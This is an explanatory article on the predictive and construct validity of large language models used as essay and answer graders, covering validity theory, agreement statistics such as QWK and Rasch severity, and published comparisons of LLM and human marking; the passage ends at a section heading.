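# Predictive validity and construct validity when large language models grade

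## What do predictive validity and construct validity mean for a grader?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer the text a user gives it. People use LLMs to mark students' essays and short answers and to score the output of other AI systems. An LLM used this way is an LLM grader or, more often in the AI literature, an "LLM judge". To find out whether a grader works, researchers usually have human experts score the same work and check how close the two sets of scores are.

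Psychologists who study tests have long distinguished between two conclusions someone might draw from such a comparison. Scores have predictive validity to the extent that they predict an external standard, such as the experts' scores or a student's later results. They have construct validity to the extent that they reflect the quality they ought to measure (the construct), such as writing ability or soundness of argument, and not something that merely goes along with it.

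Suppose a student writes an essay arguing that her town should close its main street to cars. A teacher and an LLM grade it with a rubric, a term that ETS, a large American testing organisation, uses for any scoring criteria, guide or rating scale for evaluating responses. This rubric has three criteria worth up to 6 points each: argument, evidence and language. The teacher, who is experienced, gives 5 for argument, 2 for evidence and 5 for language, because the essay is tightly reasoned and cleanly written but its traffic figures have no source. The LLM gives 4 for each criterion, so both totals are 12.

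The LLM and the teacher both give the student a total of 12, but she can't learn from the LLM's marks that her sources are missing. If she adds them, the teacher's total will go up and the LLM's may stay the same, which nobody could predict from the matching totals.

### How an LLM grader produces a score

Automated scoring is older than LLMs. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional method, in which language specialists wrote programs to extract features of a text, such as its grammar or the development of its ideas. A statistical model, in the early days often a linear regression, then combined these features to predict human ratings.

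To grade with an LLM, the user writes a prompt that contains instructions, usually the rubric, and the response to grade. The prompt may also include one or a few scored responses as examples; without any, the method is called "zero-shot". The model returns text that contains a score, or one score per criterion if the user asks for them. The temperature setting controls how much the output can vary between runs. Some users also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on human-scored responses to change its internal weights. Casabianca and colleagues point out that without fine-tuning, nothing explicitly ties the model to human ratings, and the person running it may not know how or why it produces its scores. With hand-built features, a developer could at least see the scoring model's inputs.

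Reliability is how reproducible a score is when the same grader or another one marks the work again. Severity is a grader's consistent tendency to score the same work lower or higher than other graders do. Halo is the effect of an overall impression pulling the scores on separate criteria together, which is one possible explanation for the 4, 4, 4. Holistic scoring gives a piece of work one overall score, while analytic scoring gives it a separate score for each criterion.

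A grader can be reliable without being valid, though the two are easy to confuse. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer welded to one reading, which is perfectly consistent and measures nothing. An LLM that gave every essay a 12 would be just as consistent, but its scores wouldn't measure the quality of the essays.

### Predicting a criterion

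The vocabulary of validity took shape in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a publisher should investigate before selling a test. The committee's main innovation was the term "construct validity", which two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They listed it alongside content validity, which requires showing that a test's items are a fair sample of some domain, and two kinds of validity that involve a criterion.

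A criterion is an outside measure that the investigator cares about. To validate a test against it, the investigator gives the test, obtains the criterion measure independently for the same people, and computes the correlation. If the criterion measure comes some time after the test, the study is one of predictive validity. If the two come at about the same time, it is one of concurrent validity. Cronbach and Meehl's example of concurrent validity is a multiple-choice spelling test proposed as a substitute for dictation. An LLM proposed as a substitute for a teacher is the same kind of case, so a study that compares an LLM's scores with experts' scores on the same essays provides, strictly speaking, evidence about concurrent validity.

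A predictive study in the strict sense would check whether the LLM's marks in September forecast how well the student writes the following June. This is a stronger claim than agreement between graders on the same work, because the score would have to reflect something about the student that lasts through months of learning, forgetting and changing teachers. Two graders who read the same page can also agree because neat prose impresses both. That shared preference is less likely to explain a match with a later outcome, but it still could, since next year's teacher may like neat prose too.

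Studies of LLM graders often blur the two claims, partly because "predict" has a looser meaning in machine learning, where it covers any estimate of a value the model has not seen, even if that value already exists. Casabianca and colleagues, for example, write of LLMs "predicting human ratings" of responses that humans have already read. The looser sense is harmless if the reader checks what the criterion was. Close agreement with expert scores on the same work is not evidence that the grader can forecast anything about the student.

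When an LLM's grades match a teacher's, the match is also partly evidence of reliability, because the teacher is just another reader with the same rubric. The more independent the two grading methods are, the more their agreement is evidence of validity rather than reliability. Two teachers who trained together are close to one method applied twice. An LLM and a teacher are presumably more independent, unless someone has fine-tuned the LLM on that teacher's marks.

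### When no criterion is good enough

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. They argued that construct validity becomes an issue whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality being measured. When an LLM grades an AI system's output, the construct is usually an attribute of the text.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the difference with an invented test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed a psychology exam. The 0.50 needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But it does not by itself show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. Suppose X also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, but hardly at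 all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety then looks like a good explanation and ambition a poor one. They called the laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to observations its "nomological network". Validating a test as a measure of the construct means checking predictions that follow from this network.

In the essay case, the correlation between the LLM's totals and the teacher's corresponds to the 0.50. It could be interpreted as showing that the LLM measures argumentative writing. A rival interpretation is that the LLM rewards fluent prose, which good arguers also tend to write. The same correlation is consistent with both.

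The criterion may be poor. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as compulsively rigid partly because the man straightened a desk blotter, and they saw no reason to rank that judgement above a test score. The same doubt applies to the expert reference, which is the expert score (often an average of several) that researchers treat as correct when they study LLM graders. A measure can even become more trusted than the criterion first used to support it. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. They later trusted it more than that sense because different observers got the same reading, melting points were nearly constant, and a theory of heat explained why the mercury expands.

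A low match with experts therefore doesn't prove that an LLM grader is wrong. But the thermometer became a standard through a good deal of independent evidence, and an LLM that disagrees with experts would need comparable support.

In Cronbach and Meehl's view, construct validity can rarely be expressed as a single number, but one can sometimes set limits on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84% reflects creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower limit is 0.60² = 36%. The true share seems to lie between 36% and 84%, a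 wide range that depends heavily on the definition. Someone studying an LLM grader could replace arithmetic with essay length, but the calculation would hold only if length were really independent of quality as the rubric defines it, and longer essays often contain more argument.

### The meaning of a score

By the 1990s, some theorists thought the division of validity into separate types was artificial. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the types into a single concept. In his account, validity is a property of what a score means and of the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. So the statement "this LLM is a valid grader" is incomplete unless it specifies the scores (from this model, with this prompt, on this kind of essay), the conclusion drawn from them, and how they will be used.

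Messick named two threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment leaves out part of the construct, as when an LLM grader ignores sources. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when a feature outside the construct affects the scores, as when the LLM adds points for length. Whether a feature is construct-irrelevant depends on how one defines the construct. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is construct-irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers wrote into their standards.

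Contamination can improve prediction. Messick considered a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. If the later performance that an employer or school wants to predict also requires reading, the extra reading raises the test's predictive validity. It also lowers construct validity, because it makes the scores a worse measure of subject knowledge.

### Five kinds of evidence

Test developers in the United States use the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which AERA, APA and NCME (the national associations for educational research, psychology and measurement in education) publish jointly. The 2014 edition follows the unified view, which treats validity as one concept. It no longer uses "predictive validity" as the name of a type, although research on LLMs still does. Instead, it describes five kinds of evidence, which the table applies to the essay about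 the main street.

| Kind of evidence | What it could be for the essay grader | Does a match with expert totals supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The task and the rubric cover the main parts of argumentative writing | No |
| Response processes | The grader applies the three criteria and ignores, say, formatting | No |
| Internal structure | Scores for argument, evidence and language relate to one another as the rubric implies | No |
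| Relations to other variables | Scores agree with experts, forecast later writing, and relate only weakly to other abilities | In part: the agreement with experts |
| Consequences | Students with weak evidence get help with evidence | No |

In the *Standards*, "response processes" covers the people who grade a test as well as those who take it. If judges should apply particular criteria, someone should check that they do, and that handwriting, for example, does not affect their view of an essay's content. An exception applies when it does not matter how someone reaches the answer, as in a mathematics problem with several ways to a correct solution.

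The invented teacher and LLM differ most visibly in the internal structure of their scores. Messick wanted the way an assessment combines its parts to mirror the structure of the construct, which is called structural fidelity. A simple total lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, so 5, 2, 5 and 4, 4, 4 both come to 12. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high consistency within a test, where its scores are closely related, can lower validity, and that it counts in the test's favour only where the theory of the trait calls for it. A rubric presumably separates argument from evidence because some essays have one without the other.

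Not everyone classifies agreement between human and machine scores the same way. Casabianca and colleagues put it under internal structure, along with the safeguards that keep irrelevant variance out of human ratings. Under either classification, a match on totals cannot distinguish the two sets of marks. According to the *Standards*, even a strong relation between a hiring test and job performance is ordinarily not enough to justify using the test, because strong support for one part of an interpretation does not make up for a lack of support for another.

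### Must the construct cause the score?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected much of this as needlessly complicated. In their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other measures are then irrelevant, and they argued that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score.

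Hood (2009) argues in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* that a test can be valid under this definition only if some form of scientific realism is true, roughly the view that the unobservable things in our theories really exist. This matters little for some rubric criteria, such as whether an essay gives a source for its traffic figures, since the essay either does or doesn't. It is a harder problem for "quality of style". If that is only shorthand for what experienced readers like, the attribute that has to cause the score is those readers' taste, and expert opinion becomes part of the construct itself.

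*Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) has since developed the causal view. It requires a sufficiently strong causal link, and it distinguishes the validity potential of a procedure in the abstract from the realised validity of particular scores. For graders, this would mean that a model and prompt might be able to respond to the quality of evidence, even if that quality had little effect on the scores from one batch of essays.

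A researcher would test the LLM that gave 4, 4, 4 differently under the two views. A follower of Messick would first state what the scores are for and then collect several kinds of evidence, including how well the scores match the teacher's. The scores might be valid for sorting essays for a second reader but not for telling a student what to revise. A follower of Borsboom would add the missing sources to the essay, change nothing else, have the LLM grade both versions, and try to trace how the change affected the score. Experts would still help establish that the new version is better supported, but agreement with them is not what would make the grader valid.

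A grader that fails under the *Standards* would often fail on the causal view too. If an LLM's evidence score depended on how many numbers appear on the page, that dependence would be construct-irrelevant variance under the *Standards*, and on the causal view the score would have the wrong cause. The two views differ when scores are used only for prediction. Suppose a college uses LLM scores only to forecast first-year grades, and does so accurately. Under the *Standards*, predictive evidence alone can support the claim that the scores predict those grades. On the causal view, the college has a useful predictor, but whether the scores measure writing ability is still an open question.

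## How is a grader's match with expert scores measured?

Researchers use several statistics to compare a grader's scores with an expert reference, and the same grader can do very well on one and very badly on another. Suppose experts give five essays 58, 60, 62, 64 and 66 marks out of 100. Grader A gives the same essays 68, 70, 72, 74 and 76, while Grader B gives them 62, 63, 61, 63 and 62. Grader A puts the essays in the right order but marks each one 10 too high. Grader B is never more than 4 marks from the experts, but its scores don't help tell better essays from worse ones.

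### Five statistics

Write E for the experts' score on an essay, G for the grader's score and n for the number of essays. The mean bias is the average difference, with its sign:

mean bias = Σ(G − E) / n

This measures severity relative to the experts, and a negative value means that the grader is harsher. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a grader can have no bias and still be wrong about every essay. The mean absolute error avoids this by ignoring the signs:

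mean absolute error = Σ|G − E| / n

The Pearson correlation, r, measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Let e be the distance of an expert score from the experts' average, and g the distance of a grader's score from the grader's own average. Then:

r = Σ(e × g) / √(Σe² × Σg²)

An r of 1 means the grader's scores rise in a perfect straight line with the experts', and 0 means there is no linear relation. The formula uses only each score's distance from its own side's average, so adding 10 marks to every essay leaves r unchanged. The experts' distances, e, are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Grader A has the same distances, so r = 40 / √(40 × 40) = 1. Grader B's distances are −0.2, 0.8, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.2. Multiplying them by the experts' distances gives 0.8, −1.6, 0, 1.6 and −0.8, which add up to 0, so r is also 0.

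A rank correlation uses only the order of the essays. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on the ranks of the scores, with tied scores given their average rank. Kendall's τ compares every pair of essays. If there are no ties, it equals the share of pairs that the two graders order the same way minus the share they order differently.

Research on essay scoring relies most on quadratically weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the squared disagreements between two graders with those that would arise if someone paired their scores at random:

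QWK = 1 − (observed squared disagreement / expected squared disagreement)

Identical scores give 1 and random pairing gives 0 on average. Because of the squaring, a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one. The usual calculation goes through tables of how often each pair of scores occurs, but Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, derived an equivalent formula without tables. In the notation above, it becomes:

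QWK = 2Σ(e × g) / (Σe² + Σg² + n × bias²)

Like r, the numerator is larger when the scores rise and fall together. Bias increases the denominator, which lowers the result. Grader A gets 80 / 580, or about 0.14, and Grader B gets 0.

| Statistic | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 10 | 2.6 |
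| Mean bias | +10 | +0.2 |

Which grader is better depends on the use. A is better for a teacher picking the two best essays for a prize. B is better for deciding which essays pass if the pass mark is 65. The experts would pass one of the five essays, so B makes one mistake by failing them all, while A makes four by passing them all. Subtracting 10 corrects A's scores, but no adjustment of B's scale would recover the right order.

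QWK is low for both graders and doesn't show which problem each one has. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) gives the conventional labels, from "poor" below 0.2 to "almost perfect" at 0.8 or above, but warns that the statistic is sensitive to the distribution of scores. If the experts' scores had been more spread out, at 42, 52, 62, 72 and 82, a grader who added 10 marks to each would have a QWK of 0.80 instead of 0.14, with the same errors.

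A grader can both score too high and correlate poorly with human scores. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100 and compared their scores with the average of nine people's scores. LLaMA's mean absolute error was 27.7 and its bias was +23.0, so most of its error came from scoring too high. But its correlation was also only 0.28, and subtracting 23 from every score would not change that. Qwen did somewhat better, with an error of 18.6 and a correlation of 0.34. Both models were very repeatable, and LLaMA gave exactly the same score three times for 97% of the answers.

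### Many-facet Rasch measurement

When every grader scores every essay, a simple average is enough to compare their severity. Exam boards usually have less complete data, and a rater with a low average may just have had a weak pile. Many-facet Rasch measurement estimates the quality of the essays and the severity of the graders together. It works in four steps:

1. The model divides the scale into steps between neighbouring scores. At each step it considers the odds that an essay gets the higher score and not the lower one.
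2. It expresses the logarithm of those odds as a sum: log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − α − δ − τ<sub>k</sub>. Here θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the grader, δ the difficulty of the criterion, and τ<sub>k</sub> the difficulty of moving from score k−1 to score k. All four have the same unit, the logit.
3. Software looks for the values that best account for the observed scores. Only differences between values matter, so the researcher has to choose a zero point.
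4. The researcher compares each score with what the model expected. The differences, called residuals, show how erratic a grader is and whether its scores on separate criteria move together more than they should.

If one grader is one logit more severe than another, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are 2.7 times lower. When the less severe grader has a 50% chance of giving the higher score, the more severe grader has a 27% chance.

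Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, applied the method to two certified human raters and ten LLMs that scored 120 short texts by learners of Chinese. They set the average rater's severity at zero, so adding or removing a rater would change everyone's number. On overall scores, severity ran from −0.81 logits for one human to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0, while ChatGPT 4 was almost neutral at 0.02. The two humans differed by about 0.6 logits, more than most of the LLMs differed from the average.

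Jiao and colleagues also report infit, a measure of how much a rater's scores vary around the model's expectations. The expected value is 1, but both humans were near 0.6, which the researchers read as a possible tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. The low values could also mean that the humans were more consistent than the LLMs, because the standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent (*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026). *Rating the Raters* (2026) follows the Rasch tradition of treating poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct, rather than adding terms until the model fits.

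### Twelve graders on the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026) used this method in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the largest comparison of its kind described here. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Of its 2,377 essays, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored on five criteria worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 are English school essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored every essay.

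The 12 graders were Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon's Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, and Qwen3 32B. Each scored every essay three times, except Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before the English part. A limit of 100 tokens (word fragments) per answer left the models no room to reason in writing before scoring.

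On the Portuguese essays, all 12 correlations with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but severity varied far more. On the 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. Their correlations were 0.50 and 0.53, so correlation alone would barely distinguish them. In the Rasch model, with the human scores at zero, their severities were −0.38 and 2.34 logits. When the human reference is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring scores, Llama 3.3 has a 59% chance of giving the higher one and Sonnet 4.6 has a 9% chance.

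The Portuguese reference scores are weak because they came from essay-correction websites that give one set of marks per essay and don't identify the marker. This makes it uncertain how far each LLM is from a proper human standard, but it doesn't affect the 219-point difference between LLMs. The Rasch model also fitted poorly, because each grader's five criterion scores were more alike than the model allows. Sunkavalli therefore checked the severity results against plain averages, which put the graders in the same order.

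The English essays allow a better comparison with human raters. The average scores of the two trained raters differed by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the essay set, while the LLMs' averages were spread over 15 to 33% of it. The range of eleven graders will naturally exceed the gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the LLMs varied in severity 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters. When Sunkavalli rephrased the rubric, the LLMs' old and new severity rankings agreed well in Portuguese (τ = 0.89) but much less in English (τ = 0.56).

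The LLMs' severity also seemed to depend on essay quality. They averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. Some of this is an artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include many that the marker happened to overrate, and any other grader will tend to score those lower. The English essays allow a fairer test because one rater's scores can sort the essays and the other's can serve as the comparison. The pattern held in two of the four English sets, disappeared in another and reversed in the last.

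Sunkavalli had expected differences in how harshly graders score to distort their ranking by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Some adjacent graders swapped places after correcting for severity, but the largest change was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11, so smaller ones remain possible.

### When the model changes

Companies regularly replace the models behind their services. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, and in every pair the severity of the grading changed by more than chance would explain.

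| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Change in QWK (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Correlation with human scores can improve while QWK gets worse. From Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, but QWK fell from 0.36 to 0.25 and the average score dropped by 133 points. A school that switched models between two year groups would have seen a large drop in scores even if both groups wrote equally well.

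The data refuted the pre-registered hypothesis that severity would drift while QWK stayed the same. QWK clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Monitoring QWK would therefore often reveal that something had changed, but not by how many points or in which direction. These shifts are large enough that the severity figures can't be assumed to hold for later models.

### Generalizability theory and repeated runs

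Running an erratic grader several times and averaging the scores can help, depending on where the variation comes from. Researchers can use generalizability theory to split the variation in scores into parts due to students, tasks, graders and their combinations, and then estimate how reliable a score would be with more tasks or graders.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, did this for 30 learners of Chinese, each of whom wrote two stories and two emails. Two human raters and seven older LLMs, from ChatGPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, scored all the texts. For the LLMs' overall scores on the stories, the variance due to real differences between students was 0.345. Three other parts disturb the order of the students. Some students do better on one story than on the other (0.130), some LLMs favour particular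 students (0.094), and the rest (0.311) combines all three factors with random noise. The reliability of one LLM's score on one story is the students' share:

0.345 / (0.345 + 0.130 + 0.094 + 0.311) = 0.39

The same calculation gives 0.57 for the human raters. Using two stories and two LLMs halves the first two disturbances and cuts the last to a quarter, which raises the LLMs' figure to 0.65. Song and colleagues estimated 0.71 for LLMs and 0.81 for humans across both kinds of task, again with two tasks of each kind and two graders. These estimates are rough because the study had only 30 students.

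These coefficients describe how well scores preserve the order of the students. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes relative error, which changes that order, from absolute error, which also includes anything that raises or lowers all scores, such as a grader's severity. Absolute error matters whenever there is a pass mark.

In Sunkavalli's data, differences between essays made up 57% of the variance in the Portuguese scores. Differences in the graders' severity accounted for 17%, and their disagreements about particular essays for 14%. Variation between runs of the same grader on the same essay accounted for only 8%, and averaging repeated runs can reduce only this part. Nine of the 12 LLMs reached a self-consistency of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting of 0.7, and one model gave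 identical scores across runs when Sunkavalli set the temperature to 0.

Consistency between runs did not guarantee accuracy. Even with three runs averaged, the best LLM was further from the human scores than the two trained raters were from each other on three of the four English sets. On the Portuguese essays, the typical error was still 153 to 180 points after Sunkavalli removed each grader's average bias. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out, consistency between runs also supports conclusions only about the one model and prompt tested.

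### The halo comparison

Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a grader's Rasch residuals on the separate criteria. It is high when a grader that gives an essay more than expected for grammar also tends to give it more than expected for argument. (Factor analysis is another way to study such patterns.)

This correlation averaged 0.26 for the LLMs on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for the human raters on two English sets with separate criterion scores. The gap exceeded the pre-registered threshold of 0.10 by 0.016, which would suggest that the LLMs have more halo than trained human raters. But the comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics, and the human average combined a value near zero on one English set with 0.26 on the other.

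Sunkavalli then had the LLMs score the same English essays on the same criteria as the humans and fitted one statistical model to all the graders. The result reversed, with the LLMs showing a weaker halo than the humans. On one set the LLMs' median halo was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans. On the other it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No LLM exceeded the higher human value on either set.

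This doesn't establish that LLMs have less halo than people, because the measure depends heavily on which other graders are in the analysis. The same human scores gave values from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed the humans alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the LLMs. Sunkavalli also ran the check only after seeing the original result, and regards the question as open until someone repeats the matched comparison with a plan fixed in advance.

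### Which repairs worked

Sunkavalli tested several remedies, all exploratory because they came after the pre-registered analysis. The simplest is to have people score some anchor essays, calculate the LLM's average bias on them, and subtract that bias from all its scores. This would make Grader A perfect but do almost nothing for Grader B.

The 12 LLMs were in between. Their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 191 points without correction. It fell to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well as their average reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution overfitted the anchors and did worse, at 178. A few dozen anchor essays were enough to get most of the possible improvement, but even the best correction left most of the error in place.

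With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against the human reference. Correction with 100 anchors reduced this to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were therefore still misclassified, and Sunkavalli concluded that no grader in the study was fit to make such decisions alone.

Anchors worked better against model changes. Correcting Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately, with 100 essays each, reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average. Rescoring 20 fixed essays after each update would usually have caught four of the five shifts, but catching the 19-point change in Opus would have taken about 100. Scoring each criterion in a separate request also reduced halo. Across six of the cheaper LLMs, the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

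### Physics marking

Sunkavalli's graders mostly resembled Grader A, with some ability to rank essays and large differences in severity. The graders in a study of physics marking at Durham University in England were closer to Grader B. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark structured questions, plots and short essays, and also averaged the models' marks to form a committee.

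On 771 university exam questions graded without reference solutions, the models' marks differed from the human marks by 20 to 25% of the marks available, and their rank correlations with the human marks were between 0.61 and 0.69. Another 1,151 school and textbook questions came with solutions. Giving the models these solutions cut the committee's error from 13% to 8% of the marks available and raised its rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.89.

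Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models deliberately false solutions, for instance with the sign flipped or the result ten times too large. The committee's error rose to 32%, but its rank correlation only fell to 0.77. The models became much too harsh on correct answers but still ranked most good answers above bad ones, so someone looking only at the rank correlation would have seen a modest decline. All the answers to the structured questions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so results might be worse for real students.

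The plots came from 100 student and AI submissions of 14 plots each. The three models that could read images had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the human marks, although neither the models nor the human markers had a detailed mark scheme. The task was fairly constrained, since a good plot has visible properties such as labelled axes and a sensible scale, and the models also saw the notebook leading up to each plot.

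Each of 55 scripts contained five essays of around 300 words on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and five experienced markers had graded every script. The human marks averaged 66.3. Without guidance the LLMs averaged 52.4, and a mark scheme barely changed this. Yeadon and colleagues then added five example scripts with their human marks, which raised the LLMs' average to 64.0. The LLM committee's mean absolute error fell from 13.4 to 3.2 marks, while two human markers typically differed by 6.8. But the committee's rank correlation with the human average was 0.09 without guidance and 0.03 with the examples, both indistinguishable from zero.

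The models apparently learned the typical distribution of marks from the examples. With examples, the standard deviation of the LLMs' marks fell from 11.0 to 4.3, below the humans' 6.1. An error of 3.2 is also not strong evidence of accurate marking. A rough estimate from the published spread suggests that giving every script a 66 would have produced an error of only 2 or 3 marks, because the average of five markers varies much less from script to script than one marker's grades do.

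The LLMs may have failed to rank the essays because the human markers hardly agreed on the order themselves. The average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.05, and Yeadon and colleagues put the reliability of a single marker at 0.035. By the standard formula, the average of five such markers' scores has a reliability of about 0.15, so even a grader that perfectly measured what the markers had in common would correlate only about 0.39 with that average. The 95% interval for the committee with examples ran from −0.22 to 0.28, so the committee may have had some ability to tell good essays from bad.

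Yeadon and colleagues conclude that LLM marking works best where a mark depends on explicit, observable features of the answer. Their results fit this, but the three formats also differed in who wrote the answers and how well the human markers agreed, so the study can't isolate the cause. Disagreement among the models helped identify marking errors only for the school and textbook questions. Sending a human the fifth of these answers on which the models disagreed most would have caught 59% of the committee's total error. For the essays, the same rule did worse than picking scripts at random.

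## Do LLM graders come closer to expert scores than human graders do?

Some LLM graders have come closer to expert scores than people without expertise did, and a few have agreed with a group of trained raters at least as well as one of its members did. None of the experiments below reliably shows an LLM coming closer to expert scores than an independent expert grading the same work. At two of three British universities, three models from early 2026 came barely closer to the human marks than if they had given everyone the same average mark.

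### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, the LLM and the human graders score the same work, since some work is easier to agree on, and their scores are compared with the same expert reference. The human graders must not have helped to make that reference, because if their scores were averaged into it, they would partly be compared with themselves.

Averaging the experts' scores also raises everyone else's apparent agreement. Suppose two equally good experts have the same average and spread of scores, and a quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.40 with each other. If each expert's scores have a variance of 1, their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is 0.40. The average of their scores has a variance of only (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.40) / 4 = 0.70, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. Without bias, QWK is twice the covariance divided by the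 sum of the two variances, which gives:

- a third, equally good expert against one of the two: 2 × 0.40 / (1 + 1) = 0.40
- the third expert against the average of the two: 2 × 0.40 / (1 + 0.70) = 0.47
- one of the two against the average that includes her own scores: 2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.70) = 0.82

The third expert grades no better in the second line than in the first. So an LLM that reaches 0.47 against the average has only done as well as another expert would, even though the experts reach just 0.40 with each other. Comparing the LLM with the 0.82 would be unfair to the LLM. The effect grows with the number of experts in the average, and an outside expert would reach 0.53 against an average of five.

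The comparison of LLMs with human markers on the Durham physics essays had the same problem, because only the LLMs' error was measured against the average of five markers. One remedy is to leave out each expert in turn and compare both that expert and the LLM with the other experts' average.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) warn about this effect in their own data. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and measured three behaviours: comforting the person ("Soothe"), offering another way to see the situation ("Reframe"), and agreeing with the person's account of what happened and who was in the wrong ("Endorse"). Two experts from a university counselling programme scored 60 replies, and so did Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5. About three members of the public also scored each reply. The table gives the QWK for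 each comparison, and the third column shows the result of the calculation above for a hypothetical third expert.

| Behaviour | Expert with expert | Third expert with experts' average (calculated) | Qwen with experts' average | Claude with experts' average | Public's average with experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
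| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

For Reframe, Qwen's 0.71 looks slightly better than the experts' 0.69, but a third expert would probably have reached about 0.75. For Soothe, both LLMs fall short by either standard. For Endorse, their figures are well above the experts' agreement with each other, and averaging explains only part of the gap. But the experts' 0.40 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true figure were 0.58, a third expert would also reach 0.65. Chi and colleagues warn against interpreting these figures as the LLMs outperforming the experts.

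The comparison with members of the public is cleaner because they had no part in making the reference. Both LLMs beat the public's average on all three behaviours, but the public used an adapted version of the rubric and each person saw only three replies.

### Against people without expertise

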